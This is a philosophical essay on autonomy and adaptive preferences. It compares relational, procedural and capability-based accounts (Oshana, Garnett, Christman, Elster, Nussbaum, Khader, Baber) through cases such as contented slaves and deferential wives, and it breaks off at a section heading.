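In a 2007 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana says that an autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the matters most basic to her life. De facto power is actual power, and in her chapter for the collection edited by Veltman and Piper, Oshana says that neither a legal nor a moral right to run one's own affairs is enough. A wife, for example, may have every right to leave her husband but no money, no relatives who would take her in and no court that would hear her.

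Across these works, Oshana asks roughly the following of an autonomous person:

1. She is rationally competent.
2. She acts within a framework of values and principles that she has set for herself.
3. She has not lost confidence in her own competence.
4. She has a range of options that she can realistically hope to achieve.
5. She has actual power and authority over the choices, actions and relationships that shape her life.
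6. Nobody holds her under severe constraint, coercion or subordination.

Procedural theorists could accept the requirements about competence and values, or similar ones. But on Oshana's constitutive view, a person without options or power lacks autonomy even if her ability to reflect is undamaged.

This is an account of global autonomy, so it concerns a person's life over time. Oshana requires control only over matters in which people have a fundamental interest, such as choosing a partner, deciding whether to have children and pursuing a career. An academic and a day labourer need different practical arrangements to direct their lives, but she counts each as autonomous only if that person can do so without undue sacrifice.

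### From the serf to the released prisoner

Oshana argues that medieval serfs lacked autonomy however well their lord treated them, because he controlled the routine business of their lives. In her more detailed example, "Taliban Woman," a woman may not earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling, must wear a burqa in public, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. She knows that any show of independence will bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana says that even if the woman endorses all of these rules, her plan of life survives only because somebody else wills it. If the men in charge changed their minds, her own approval would not protect it.

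Oshana says the same of people who deliberately enter such conditions. A man might consider for years whether to become a slave and decide, under no pressure, that the life would suit him. Oshana can accept that he made this decision autonomously. But once he belongs to a master, he has no more control over his life than a slave captured by raiders, so in her view he is no more autonomous, even though he chose slavery.

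Oshana likewise says that Hill's deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". She attributes this to the wife's relations with other people and to the institutions of her society, whereas a strong substantive theorist would object to what the wife wants. For Oshana, a woman who hated serving her husband but had no way to stop would lack autonomy, as would one who loved it.

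The released prisoner is the reverse case. He is rationally competent and now lives in conditions that allow him to run his own life, but he would prefer to go back to prison. On Oshana's account, he is autonomous from the day of his release, despite wanting to return. He would lose his autonomy if he went back, because the guards would then direct his days. According to the encyclopedia, her account is content-neutral in one sense, because no desire or conception of the good disqualifies anyone from being autonomous. Oshana likewise says that what matters is a person's influence and authority over her life, "whatever her choices are for".

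However, the prisoner case casts doubt on the verdict that the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy. Under Garnett's stipulations, nobody is coercing her and she has decent alternatives. She resembles a released prisoner who wants someone to direct him and has found a willing friend. If she could take back control whenever she chose, it is hard to see what power she lacks. Oshana can insist that real marriages of this kind hardly ever meet those stipulations, and she is probably right. But then the wife lacks autonomy because of facts about money, law and custom that Hill did not mention, and Oshana would have to reconsider the verdict for a society where those facts did not hold.

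### What the verdict leaves open

For Oshana, the contented slave clearly lacks autonomy because he is a slave. She can say this without a theory of how people acquire desires, and it holds whether he schooled himself to be content or a tyrant conditioned him. This is an advantage over Christman's test, which does not clearly settle whether the self-schooled slave is autonomous.

Oshana's verdict rests only on the fact that both men are slaves, so it leaves open whether either man's values are his own. The encyclopedia notes that people living in slavery could lack global autonomy and still have local autonomy with respect to particular preferences. The self-schooled slave's indifference to luxury might be as much his own as any free philosopher's, while the conditioned slave's devotion to his master might be entirely the tyrant's work.

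On Oshana's account, circumstances are enough to show that both slaves lack autonomy, but the difference between them would matter if they were freed. Each would then have the power to direct his own life, but Oshana also requires a person to act on a framework of values that he has set for himself, and it is doubtful whether the conditioned man has done so. To find out, she would need to examine where his values came from or how he now regards them, which are the questions Christman tried to answer.

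The same holds for the two deferential wives, Clara and Edith. If the law gives husbands control of their wives' property and movements, neither woman is autonomous, and Edith's education and years of earning her own living make no difference. If the law treats spouses equally and both women could leave, the difference between their upbringings matters again.

Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that philosophers disagree about such cases partly because autonomy has several dimensions. Self-determination requires the external opportunity to make and carry out important decisions, self-governance requires the skills to do so, and self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to do so. Oshana's theory deals with self-determination, Friedman's and Meyers's with self-governance, and Westlund's with self-authorization. On this scheme, the articulate slave imagined above could have a good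 deal of self-governance and self-authorization but almost no self-determination, which seems a fair description of him. The encyclopedia notes that Mackenzie's proposal leaves open, among other questions, whether someone who is strong in two dimensions but lacks the third is autonomous overall.

### The hounded woman and the cost of refusing

Joseph Raz made autonomy depend partly on a person's circumstances before Oshana did. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagined a woman alone on a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her continually. She is intelligent and plans well, and nobody coerces or manipulates her, but she has to spend all her thought and energy on staying alive. Raz judged that she isn't autonomous, because autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as mental ability and independence from other people. She has many choices, such as where to hide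 and when to sleep, but she has to make all of them to avoid being eaten.

The hounded woman shows that someone can lose control over her life without another person taking it. A favoured household slave, by contrast, might be free on most days to choose among music, study and good company, while his master keeps the power to end all of it. Raz can also deny that the slave is autonomous, because he lacks independence, but an adequate range of options would not be enough to make him autonomous.

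Raz adds that many of the options must be morally acceptable. This requirement applies to the options a person has, so she remains free to want anything. Khader read it roughly as a restriction on what an autonomous person can value, and took Raz to be committed to saying that a bullfighter, who risks his life for sport, does not choose autonomously. Stoljar answers, in her chapter for Veltman and Piper, that this misreads Raz. A man who could have done many worthwhile things can choose bullfighting autonomously even if it is a bad choice. Raz holds only that autonomy has no value when people use it for bad ends.

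Stoljar's 2014 chapter also changes her earlier position. She still thinks only a substantive theory can explain why a woman's desire for her own oppression seems non-autonomous, but she no longer thinks the theory must restrict the content of the woman's desires. Instead she considers a condition that the social theorist Jon Elster proposed. If a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Khader describes an elderly Javanese woman who learned as a child that women must discipline themselves because they, unlike men, are capable of it. Her self-denial extends to going hungry. Stoljar thinks the woman's desire to go without food fails Elster's condition, because she was never free to flout the norms that led to it.

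Taken literally, the condition would count too many preferences as non-autonomous. A short man who gives up hope of playing professional basketball was not free to do otherwise either, but nobody thinks his new ambitions are any less his own. Stoljar follows Martha Nussbaum in treating the condition as a moral one. On this reading, a preference is non-autonomous when the person has it only because unjust social arrangements limited her options. The short man's new ambitions pass this test because his height is not an injustice. Stoljar therefore needs a view about which limits are unjust, but not about which desires are bad.

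It also matters how free a woman must be to flout a norm. If she had to be able to defy it without any penalty, hardly anyone would pass, since people who break the customs of their family or profession usually suffer for it in some way. If defiance only had to be physically possible, Taliban Woman would pass. For cases between these extremes, Oshana asks what is at risk and whether it belongs to a significant area of the person's life, how much effort she would need to challenge the threat, and what she would have to give up in the struggle. A wife whose neighbours would gossip about her if she took a job risks something fairly minor. If she would lose her children, the matter is central to her life and few people could bear the loss.

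Oshana applies these questions to the hotel maids, waitresses and nursing-home aides whom Barbara Ehrenreich described in *Nickel and Dimed*, a book about low-wage work in the United States. Someone who is one pay cheque from homelessness can't easily refuse an employer's demands. Oshana regards such labour as consistently exploitative and destructive of autonomy, although no law subordinates these workers as the apartheid laws subordinated black South Africans.

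Asking what people must risk to control their own lives also helps Oshana answer an objection from Diana Meyers. Meyers observes that some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish by fighting oppressive norms, which suggests that autonomy is possible even under a regime like Taliban Woman's. Such people show initiative and strength of mind, but Oshana can reply that they must fight, and risk punishment, for control that other people have without a struggle. Some resisters win control over parts of their lives, and to that extent Oshana should count them as more autonomous than neighbours who submit.

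### Does the account build in an ideal of equality?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman (2004) raised a more general procedural objection in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, arguing that Oshana is implicitly committed to an egalitarian ideal. If autonomy requires a certain social standing, then people whose political system denies them that standing are not autonomous, however sincerely they accept the system. Even someone who prefers a traditional hierarchy after long reflection would not count as governing herself. Christman thinks this puts a view about the best society into the definition of self-government.

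His worry extends beyond marriage. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates what Christman means by perfectionism with a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience to superiors. On some theories, an officer who wholeheartedly affirms this code after sustained reflection on his life still isn't autonomous. Christman prefers a test that doesn't exclude traditional ways of life by definition merely because they offend Western individualists. He also thinks people who want to end oppression should work within a framework that leaves room for as many voices as possible.

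Oshana argues in her 2014 chapter that anyone who respects a moral and legal right to autonomy must be committed to feminism, by which she means the belief in equal rights for women and the effort to secure them. She accepts in her 2006 book that her account is in a sense perfectionist. But she also calls our commitment to autonomy defeasible, meaning other considerations can outweigh it. Someone who enters a strict religious order may gain more in faith and companionship than she loses in control over her life. If autonomy is one good among several, we can say she has given some of it up without saying she has made a mistake.

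This reply answers much of Christman's objection but concedes part of it. Oshana does treat power over one's own life as a good that people can lack without missing it. Yet Christman seems to overstate how much equality the account requires. A soldier who enlists for three years and obeys orders on duty may keep control over whom he marries, where he eventually lives and what he does afterwards. Many ranks and inequalities leave people with that much power. The account rules out arrangements in which one person controls the central matters of another's life, as masters and feudal lords did, but not every departure from equality.

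Humphries (2025) takes a similar line in *Defending Relational Autonomy*. He grants that accounts like Oshana's are perfectionist but argues that their perfectionism is so "thin" that it should trouble nobody. He also rejects Khader's charge of paternalism. Paternalists need power over the people they want to help, and accounts like Oshana's oppose such power. A reformer who forced the contented slave to live independently under supervision would have the same kind of power over him as the master had.

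Critics object that too few of us are autonomous by Oshana's standard. Humphries replies that we do lack autonomy in ways that may surprise us, and that this is a problem with the world rather than with the theory. His reply is convincing if autonomy comes in degrees and full autonomy is an aspiration. The reply would be alarming if "autonomous" meant having the basic status that protects adults from being treated like children, since a waitress with no savings has that status as securely as a tenured professor. Oshana's verdict on low-wage workers makes sense only as a claim about how much control they have, and it should have no bearing on whether they can speak for themselves.

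Some critics have a different worry. Westlund thinks it problematic to assume that a woman's subordinate position by itself undermines her self-government if she freely and authentically accepts it. Contradicting her own view of what makes her life go well may seem disrespectful. The encyclopedia cites Daventry and Stoljar for the reply that calling someone non-autonomous does not by itself imply disrespect. This reply is easier to accept for Oshana's theory than for theories on which the fault lies in the woman's mind. Telling Taliban Woman that the law gives her no say over her children is a criticism of the law, and she could agree that it does so and still think it a good law.

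### Autonomy as being hard to push around

Oshana combines psychological requirements with social ones. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life* (2014), uses only a social condition, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. On this view self-rule means the absence of rule by others, so Garnett doesn't need a theory of which desires belong to the true self.

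Not all influence is subjection. If someone makes you a threat or an offer that you could reasonably refuse, you aren't subject to his will when you go along with it. You also aren't subject to his will if you would endorse his influence knowing what he intended, unless earlier subjection produced that endorsement. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit isn't subject to his will, but she is if he also plants a desire to buy his book. A person can also be subject to someone who isn't trying to control her. Garnett's example is a woman whose husband flies into violent rages when his desires go unsatisfied. He hardly thinks about her, but she has no reasonable choice except to satisfy his desires.

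Garnett measures autonomy by how easily others could subject a person, whether or not they do. He imagines a man who has inherited a slave, has no interest in owning one, feels under pressure not to free him, and leaves him largely alone. The slave still badly lacks autonomy, because the law would support his master in doing whatever he liked. Garnett's view builds on the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has revived, that people are unfree when they live at another's mercy, even if the other is kind. The contented slave's feelings are irrelevant, as is the master's kindness, because neither reduces the master's power.

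Garnett then reintroduces many of the conditions that other theorists require, as protections against subjection. Legal status protects people from violence and threats. Confidence in their own judgment makes them harder to manipulate. In the film *Gaslight*, for example, a husband hides his crimes by persuading his wife that she is losing her mind. Critical reflection weakens the hold that people's parents and teachers have over them in adulthood. Garnett compares two schools that teach the same kind of beliefs, one as dogma and the other while teaching its pupils to question what they learn. Pupils of the dogmatic school will almost certainly go on acting as their teachers intended, while pupils of the other school are only somewhat likely to do so.

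Clara and Edith fit this comparison well, since only Clara's upbringing prevented second thoughts. Clara may now be grateful for it, but her gratitude doesn't count as endorsement if her parents' control produced it. Garnett admits that everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of parents and educators, so the two women differ only in degree. This is less than Christman hoped to establish about Clara, but it does distinguish her upbringing from an ordinary one without any judgment about deference.

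Garnett's single condition has some odd results. It implies that arrogance increases autonomy, because arrogant people are hard to influence. Garnett replies that a trait can increase autonomy and still be bad to have. He also accepts that cats tend to be more autonomous than dogs. Raz's hounded woman would count as autonomous too, provided that no person was in a position to rule her. Garnett regards his disagreement with Raz as largely verbal. He would say that she lacks freedom, a broader good that includes having worthwhile options.

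Garnett thinks that Christman's criticisms don't apply to his view, because they are criticisms of social accounts of particular choices. He describes a Western woman who chooses to marry a Saudi man and move to his country, where the law gives women a lower status. Her choice may be perfectly autonomous, and he says we must respect it to the extent that we must respect autonomous choices, even though the life she has chosen contains less autonomy. Garnett designed his account to assess people's lives, and he says it doesn't determine which of their choices or preferences are autonomous, so we can't use it to infer from the slave's circumstances whether his contentment is his own.

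In his later paper on the deferential wife, Garnett extends the idea to a woman whom nobody could coerce. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for acting, whatever those desires are. A wife who moves house because she loves her husband and cares how his life goes is not deferring in this sense. She defers if the mere fact that he wants to move counts heavily with her, as it would even if he wanted something pointless. Garnett argues that her husband then rules her, even if he has no legal power over her and would never threaten her. His argument gives a reason, which Oshana's account lacked, to deny that Hill's wife is fully autonomous even in a society where she is free to leave. But that reason depends partly on how she responds to her husband's wishes, and she could end his rule without any change in him or the law.

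## Is the fault in such preferences a loss of autonomy or a loss of wellbeing?

Garnett, like Oshana and Christman, explains what is wrong with the deferential wife's life as a failure of self-government. Writers on poverty and development often start with wellbeing instead. If a woman who gets too little to eat says she is content, the most obvious problem is her hunger, which would remain even if she governed herself perfectly. These writers speak of adaptive preferences, roughly those that people have lowered to fit bad circumstances. The theorist who introduced the term thought such preferences threatened autonomy, but many who later adopted it think they mainly damage wellbeing.

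### Elster's fox

In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) used the fable of the fox and the grapes to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing by being denied them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify denying them to him.

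According to Elster, desires that can't be satisfied are hard to live with, and the mind can relieve the strain by downgrading whatever is out of reach. He said this happens "behind my back", meaning that the person doesn't choose it and need not notice it. In what Elster called character planning, by contrast, someone understands why he is frustrated and sets out to change his desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Adaptation also differs from manipulation, because the pressure comes from the person's own need for relief. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, Elster argued that subjects glorify their rulers because resentment would be intolerable, and that the rulers benefit from this contentment but could not have produced it deliberately.

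These distinctions add a third contented slave to the one a tyrant conditioned and the one who schooled himself to be content. The third stops minding his slavery after some years, though nobody tried to change his desires and he didn't plan to change them himself. Only this third slave has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Elster thought the conditioned slave's wants were non-autonomous too, but he was prepared to call the self-schooled slave free, because that slave can do everything he autonomously wants to do. Christman held that the chains still restrained the self-schooled slave.

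Elster admitted that he had no general criterion for autonomous wants, and that we seldom have direct evidence of how a want arose. He therefore tentatively suggested checking, as a sign of autonomy, how a person's preferences change when her options change. His condition is that no strict preference may be reversed, so she may not strictly prefer x to y before the change and y to x after it. A preference may still fade into indifference, or indifference may grow into a preference. In his example of a reversal, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there, but once inside he comes to prefer being a guard to being free. If he had merely become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery. By this standard, the self-schooled slave passes if he no longer cares whether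 he is free, but fails if he now prefers slavery.

Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution shows why he was concerned with autonomy as well as welfare. In the example, people in a pre-industrial society are content with what they have. Industrialisation makes them richer but raises their wants even faster, so they become less satisfied, although they wouldn't go back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say that the change was for the worse. Elster found this unacceptable because the change released people from adaptive preferences, and he thought that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of welfare. He conceded that some of the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations rather than higher aspirations. The argument also depends on measuring welfare by satisfaction. If food, health and education are good for people regardless of what they want,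 anyone who gained these things gained in wellbeing, and we can say so without mentioning autonomy.

### Harmless adjustments and lifelong habits

Elster's criterion is historical, or "backward-looking" as he described his own approach, and it is as content-neutral as Christman's. The test is whether a want arose through a particular unconscious mechanism, and the want could be for anything from fruit to a subordinate place in a marriage. Unlike Christman, Elster doesn't ask what the person would think of the process if she knew about it.

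The same mechanism also helps people get on with their lives. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, observes that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off for it. Most people who once hoped to be great singers give up that hope without deciding to. These adjustments fail Elster's criterion, as does that of the slave who stopped minding enslavement.

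Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster never explains why. In his 1983 book, Elster treated autonomous desires as whatever remains after we remove the products of bad mechanisms, so he couldn't appeal to autonomy to show that the mechanisms are bad. Colburn argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it involves covert influence, which means that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox in the fable could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The fault can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't consciously arrange to feel hungry or sleepy either, and nobody regards those desires as a threat to autonomy. Hunger doesn't involve covert influence, since a person can know exactly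 why she wants food and still want it.

This repair is also content-neutral, and it handles the child well, since she can later learn why she stopped wanting to fly without wanting to start again. It helps less with someone who has known only deprivation. Jayamma, one of the Indian women whose lives Nussbaum describes, hauled bricks at a kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work and could not be promoted. She didn't protest or spend energy being upset, because she knew this was how things were and would be. If she never hoped for anything else, she had no frustrated desire to relieve, and Elster's test for reversals would have no earlier ranking to compare with her present one. She also seems to have known well why she put up with the work, so Colburn's covert influence may be absent too.

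LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's "sour grapes" is only one kind of adaptation. In a wider sense, people have adapted when they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. This describes Jayamma better, but someone then has to judge how much contentment her circumstances warrant.

### Vasanti and the central capabilities

Nussbaum accepts that task. Her best-known example is Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but saw it as something that women who depend on men have to put up with, not as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left, and her own family took her in. In a lecture, Nussbaum (2012) says that Vasanti later earned a small income making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, and that her brothers lent her the money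 for another machine. She disliked depending on them, so she got a bank loan with the help of SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, and paid them back.

Nussbaum thinks we have to identify what was wrong with Vasanti's resignation by looking at what she went without, not at how the resignation arose, since the child who gives up wanting to fly is resigned too. Nussbaum therefore lists ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Vasanti had adapted to a lack of bodily integrity, whereas a person can have all ten capabilities without being able to fly.

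To justify the list, Nussbaum starts from an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what it requires. She tests the answers against our firmest moral convictions and against rival theories, and is ready to revise either side until they fit. She also hopes for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies accept the list for political purposes, each for their own reasons. She gives desires a supporting role, because what people want once they are educated and unafraid is some evidence for the list, and because a society that secures these capabilities is more likely to last if people who have gained them don't want to lose them. But she doesn't give desires the final word, because then Vasanti's resignation would count against including bodily integrity.

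The list sets a minimum for what a society should make possible, but it leaves people free not to use what they have, as when someone with plenty of food fasts. Nussbaum could therefore have no political complaint about Hill's deferential wife, as long as the wife is really able to plan a different life and live it safely.

Nussbaum can condemn the beatings whether or not Vasanti accepts them, so she doesn't need to decide whether the acceptance was autonomous. The list gives us a reason not to leave Vasanti in her marriage merely because she is resigned to it, but it doesn't show that Vasanti's outlook wasn't her own. It also doesn't define adaptive preferences. Khader notes that Nussbaum relies on persuasive examples of them.

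### Khader's definition

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that we need a theory of the good to distinguish adaptive preferences from preferences that deserve public respect. She argues that procedural tests of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance, even though they would let a development agency question people's preferences without taking sides on how people should live.

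Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, offers a definition, which the book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that people might change it if they examined it critically and experienced conditions more conducive to flourishing.

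This definition keeps none of Elster's psychological conditions. The preference may be conscious and rational, and the person need not have downgraded anything. The second condition doesn't even require that bad circumstances caused the preference, because Khader wants to avoid portraying people as mere victims of their circumstances. If Jayamma really is content with her wages, her contentment can be adaptive in this sense even if she never wanted more. Clara's deference is probably adaptive too, given her upbringing, but the second condition seems to exclude Edith's.

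Khader denies, for several reasons, that the fault is a lack of autonomy. She examines three procedural theories and finds each implausible, morally objectionable or unsuited to development work. She thinks substantive theories would lead agencies to encourage people to abandon their whole system of values. Calling a woman non-autonomous also directs attention to her attitudes and away from the deprivation around her. It suggests a general defect, whereas people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. A woman who thinks it right to eat last may still fight hard for her daughter's schooling, and someone who wants to help her could build on that. In a 2012 article, Khader further argued that we can identify adaptive preferences without denying women's agency.

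The reviewer objects that most of this is beside the point. Telling people to abandon their culture may be wrong or useless, but that doesn't show whether their preferences are autonomous. This is a fair criticism of the practical arguments, but not of Khader's claim that procedural tests select the wrong preferences. A rich man may never have examined his belief that a person is worth what he earns, yet his preferences are no concern of a development agency. A woman may reflect well and still settle for a life that harms her. These cases show that being non-autonomous and being adaptive in Khader's sense are different properties, though a single preference can have both, as Clara's may.

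### Does the third condition restore a procedural test?

Khader's third condition looks rather like the tests she rejects. Christman asks whether a person would repudiate a value if she reflected on it adequately, and Khader asks whether people might give up a preference if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

The two tests still differ, because Christman describes adequate reflection without saying what is good for people, whereas we can't apply Khader's condition until we know which circumstances help people flourish. An agency can also partly check Khader's prediction by improving people's circumstances and seeing whether their preferences change. Khader doesn't infer from such a change that the old preference wasn't the person's own.

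The condition still faces a familiar problem. A tyrant might indoctrinate a slave so thoroughly that neither argument nor freedom would change his mind. If the condition is about this particular slave, his preference isn't adaptive, although his case seems worse than most. Khader's wording mentions what "people" might do, so the condition could instead be about people in general. Most slaves would presumably come to value freedom if they had it, so the indoctrinated slave's preference would then count as adaptive. But his own response would no longer matter, and the condition would add little to the claim that slavery is bad for people.

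Suppose a woman grows up poor, takes up severe religious fasting, and keeps to it after years of plenty and a great deal of thought. Without the third condition, Khader's account would put her in the same class as the self-denying Javanese woman in Khader's example. If we want to treat them differently, the most likely reason is that the first woman has kept her preference in better conditions and after scrutiny. Khader's account is therefore mixed. It uses a theory of the good to identify suspect preferences, then clears some of them by testing how people would respond.

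### Baber on desires and preferences

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that adaptive preferences are much rarer than this literature suggests. She distinguishes preferences from desires. She thinks Elster and Nussbaum use "desire" to mean a felt craving that causes frustration when unsatisfied. A preference is a disposition to choose, so a woman prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation with all the relevant information. People can stop craving what they still prefer. Baber has dieted for so long that she no longer yearns for cheese, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight. Likewise, the fox in the fable still preferred grapes, because he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach.

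On this account, Vasanti's preferences were never deformed. She ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and life on the street last. She believed, with good reason, that she couldn't have the first. When her family took her back, contrary to custom, she chose the home without beatings. Baber thinks Jayamma was equally sensible not to waste energy on indignation, since she had seen how life went for other women in her position.

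Khader agrees with part of this. She warns against "psychologizing the structural", or treating someone's best choice in a bad situation as what she wants all things considered. She also discusses a woman who risks HIV infection by not insisting on protection, because she would lose her income and safety if she angered her husband. Khader thinks some choices are both rational and motivated by adaptive preferences, and that in such cases outsiders should try to change only the woman's conditions. Her reviewer asks why we should call these preferences adaptive at all when nothing is wrong with them.

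But Baber's account of Vasanti is compatible with Nussbaum's. Nussbaum said that Vasanti considered the beatings bad, which is consistent with Baber's ranking. She also claimed that Vasanti didn't see them as a wrong her husband was doing to her. A woman can wish her husband would stop beating her and still believe he is entitled to do it. Baber calls Nussbaum's similar claims about Jayamma speculative, because Nussbaum hadn't discussed with these women what they thought their rights were.

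Surveys suggest that the belief was common in some countries. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin, it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suspects that many respondents were reporting their community's rules without endorsing them, and that they later learned, through education and wider contacts, to distinguish those rules from their own views. That may account for some of the decline, but the figures would be the same if women had accepted the rule and then changed their minds.

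Baber's definition of preference also relies on an imagined choice. If a woman has never heard of another moral code, what she prefers depends on how she would choose if she had. Babbitt predicted that the deferential wife would still choose deference with full information, and Baber allows that some women might. Baber can't say that such a woman would be better off with equality, since she holds that people are better off only when they get what they prefer. She also regards autonomy as valuable only when it helps people to satisfy their preferences. She can therefore say that most subordinate women are badly off, but not that Edith is.

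The dispute affects what outsiders should do. Baber recommends money, decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing, and dismisses consciousness-raising programmes as wasteful and humiliating. If she is right, people will take better options once they believe those options are real. She contrasts Vasanti with Kristin Ehnmark, a hostage in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery who begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that Ehnmark's preferences had changed, but thinks this is rare. In Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Afterwards, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Those demands are consistent with both Nussbaum's conclusion that the programme changed the women's preferences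 and Baber's that it taught them what they could get.

### Judging the options

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes a general form of Baber's complaint that theorists seem to cast doubt on people's rationality when they dismiss strongly held preferences as unreliable. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) tries to use the concept of adaptive preferences to criticise injustice without this disrespect. Unlike Khader, she bases her account on autonomy. She calls it indirectly substantive because it sets requirements for the options a person has, not for the one she prefers.

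Suppose that two women both want a traditional marriage in which the husband decides. If one of them could have studied, supported herself or stayed single, an account of this kind gives us no reason to object to her preference. If the other had no such alternatives, we can question whether her preference is autonomous, but our criticism is of her society rather than her values or reasoning. This resembles Raz's requirement of adequate options and Stoljar's later concern with unjust limits on them. We also need a view of what makes options good enough before we can say whether someone has autonomy.

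An account based on options has more difficulty when better options come only after the preference has formed. Christman's woman in the new society has many opportunities, but she still wants what she was trained to want early on. Her preference looks autonomous if we consider her present options, but not if we consider the options she had when it formed. Considering those earlier options makes the account include a historical test.

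### Who decides what flourishing is?

Nussbaum has to say which capabilities are central, Khader what basic flourishing includes, and Terlazzo which options are good enough. Philosophers and officials who make such judgments are usually much better off than the people whose preferences they question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. Nussbaum listens to poor women, but she also decides which of their opinions to discount as products of deprivation. A woman who agrees with her list of central capabilities seems to confirm it, but Nussbaum can take disagreement as a sign of how far the woman has adapted.

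People who accept the list still have to interpret it. Baber asks what counts as a life of normal length, since she lives in a rich country and expects to reach 85, far longer than most people in history have lived. She also points out that farmers can't tolerate predators that threaten their livestock, even though the list includes concern for animals.

Khader answers worries like Jaggar's with what she calls deliberative perfectionism. An aid worker begins with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing that needs little controversial justification, then works out what it requires together with the women concerned. Khader also warns against mistaking a different way of life for a deprived one. The Javanese woman might explain that she fasts to express self-discipline, which she values. The aid worker could then help her look for ways of being disciplined that don't leave her hungry, without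 asking her to give up the ideal.

Asking people also affects how agencies measure success. Khader criticises organisations that treat a woman as empowered once a small loan lets her earn money. The income may leave her vulnerable to exploitation by her husband or make him more violent. Khader concludes that income and extra choices empower a woman only if they help her to flourish. The reviewer agrees, but thinks that judging the value of income by how violent husbands react to it gives those husbands too much say. The reviewer thinks an agency should both raise women's incomes and work to reduce the violence.

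Deliberation can't entirely remove the outsider's judgment. If aid workers accept everything people say about flourishing, the preferences in question will help set the standard by which they are judged. If the workers discount some of it, they are doing what Nussbaum does. Khader's method works best where people already want basic goods such as food and safety and disagree mainly about how to get them. She admits that some people don't want to flourish and that these are the difficult cases for her theory. Her reviewer suggests considering how such preferences affect other people. A woman who thinks wives should submit to beatings, and teaches this to her daughters, helps keep them in danger. That danger is a reason to oppose her preference even if it is her own and she would be no better off without it.

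## Can any procedural test exclude these cases without a value premise?

Nussbaum and Khader openly rely on a view of what is good for people, which procedural theorists hope to do without. Christman places no limits on what people may value, yet his test can explain why Clara may fail to govern herself, because her parents trained her to defer and punished her for asking questions. This explanation depends on her upbringing and doesn't require a judgment about whether deference is good or bad. It is harder to see how a proceduralist could object to the case of Edith, who defers to her husband after getting a good education, earning her own living for several years and having many arguments with friends who disagree.

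### The argument from matched processes

Imagine another woman, Ruth, who values independence as firmly as Edith values deference. Ruth's parents taught her that a wife should never let her husband decide for her. Like Edith, she had a good education and argued with friends who disagreed, and she spent several years lodging with a couple whose marriage was much like Edith's. She knows a different upbringing would probably have given her different views, but she has thought about this and still wants an independent life. If we describe how each woman came to her value without saying what the value is, the two descriptions are the same.

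Pairs like this support a general argument about content-neutral procedural tests:

1. Such a test considers only formal features of how a person formed a value, or of how she would reflect on it, and never what the value is.
2. If two people's values match in all these features, the test must therefore pass both or fail both.
3. Any acceptable test passes some people who value independence.
4. At least one of those people could have a counterpart who values deference and matches her in every formal feature.
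5. Therefore, any acceptable test of this kind passes some possible person who values deference.

Procedural tests can still exclude a deferential wife if something went wrong in how she came to defer, or would go wrong if she reflected on it, but they can't exclude her simply for deferring.

The argument also applies to women who fail the procedural test. Suppose Joan's upbringing was as harsh and closed as Clara's, except that her parents called deferential wives wicked. Joan now insists on independence and has never examined the idea. If Clara's deference isn't her own, Joan's independence isn't either. People who worry about Clara seldom worry about women like Joan, which suggests that Clara's upbringing is only part of what bothers them.

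The first two premises follow from what it means for a test to be procedural and content-neutral. Someone could reject the third by claiming that nobody is autonomous, but then Edith would fail only because everyone does. The fourth is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that a person can come to value deference through a process with nothing wrong in it.

### Can someone come to value deference by a sound process?

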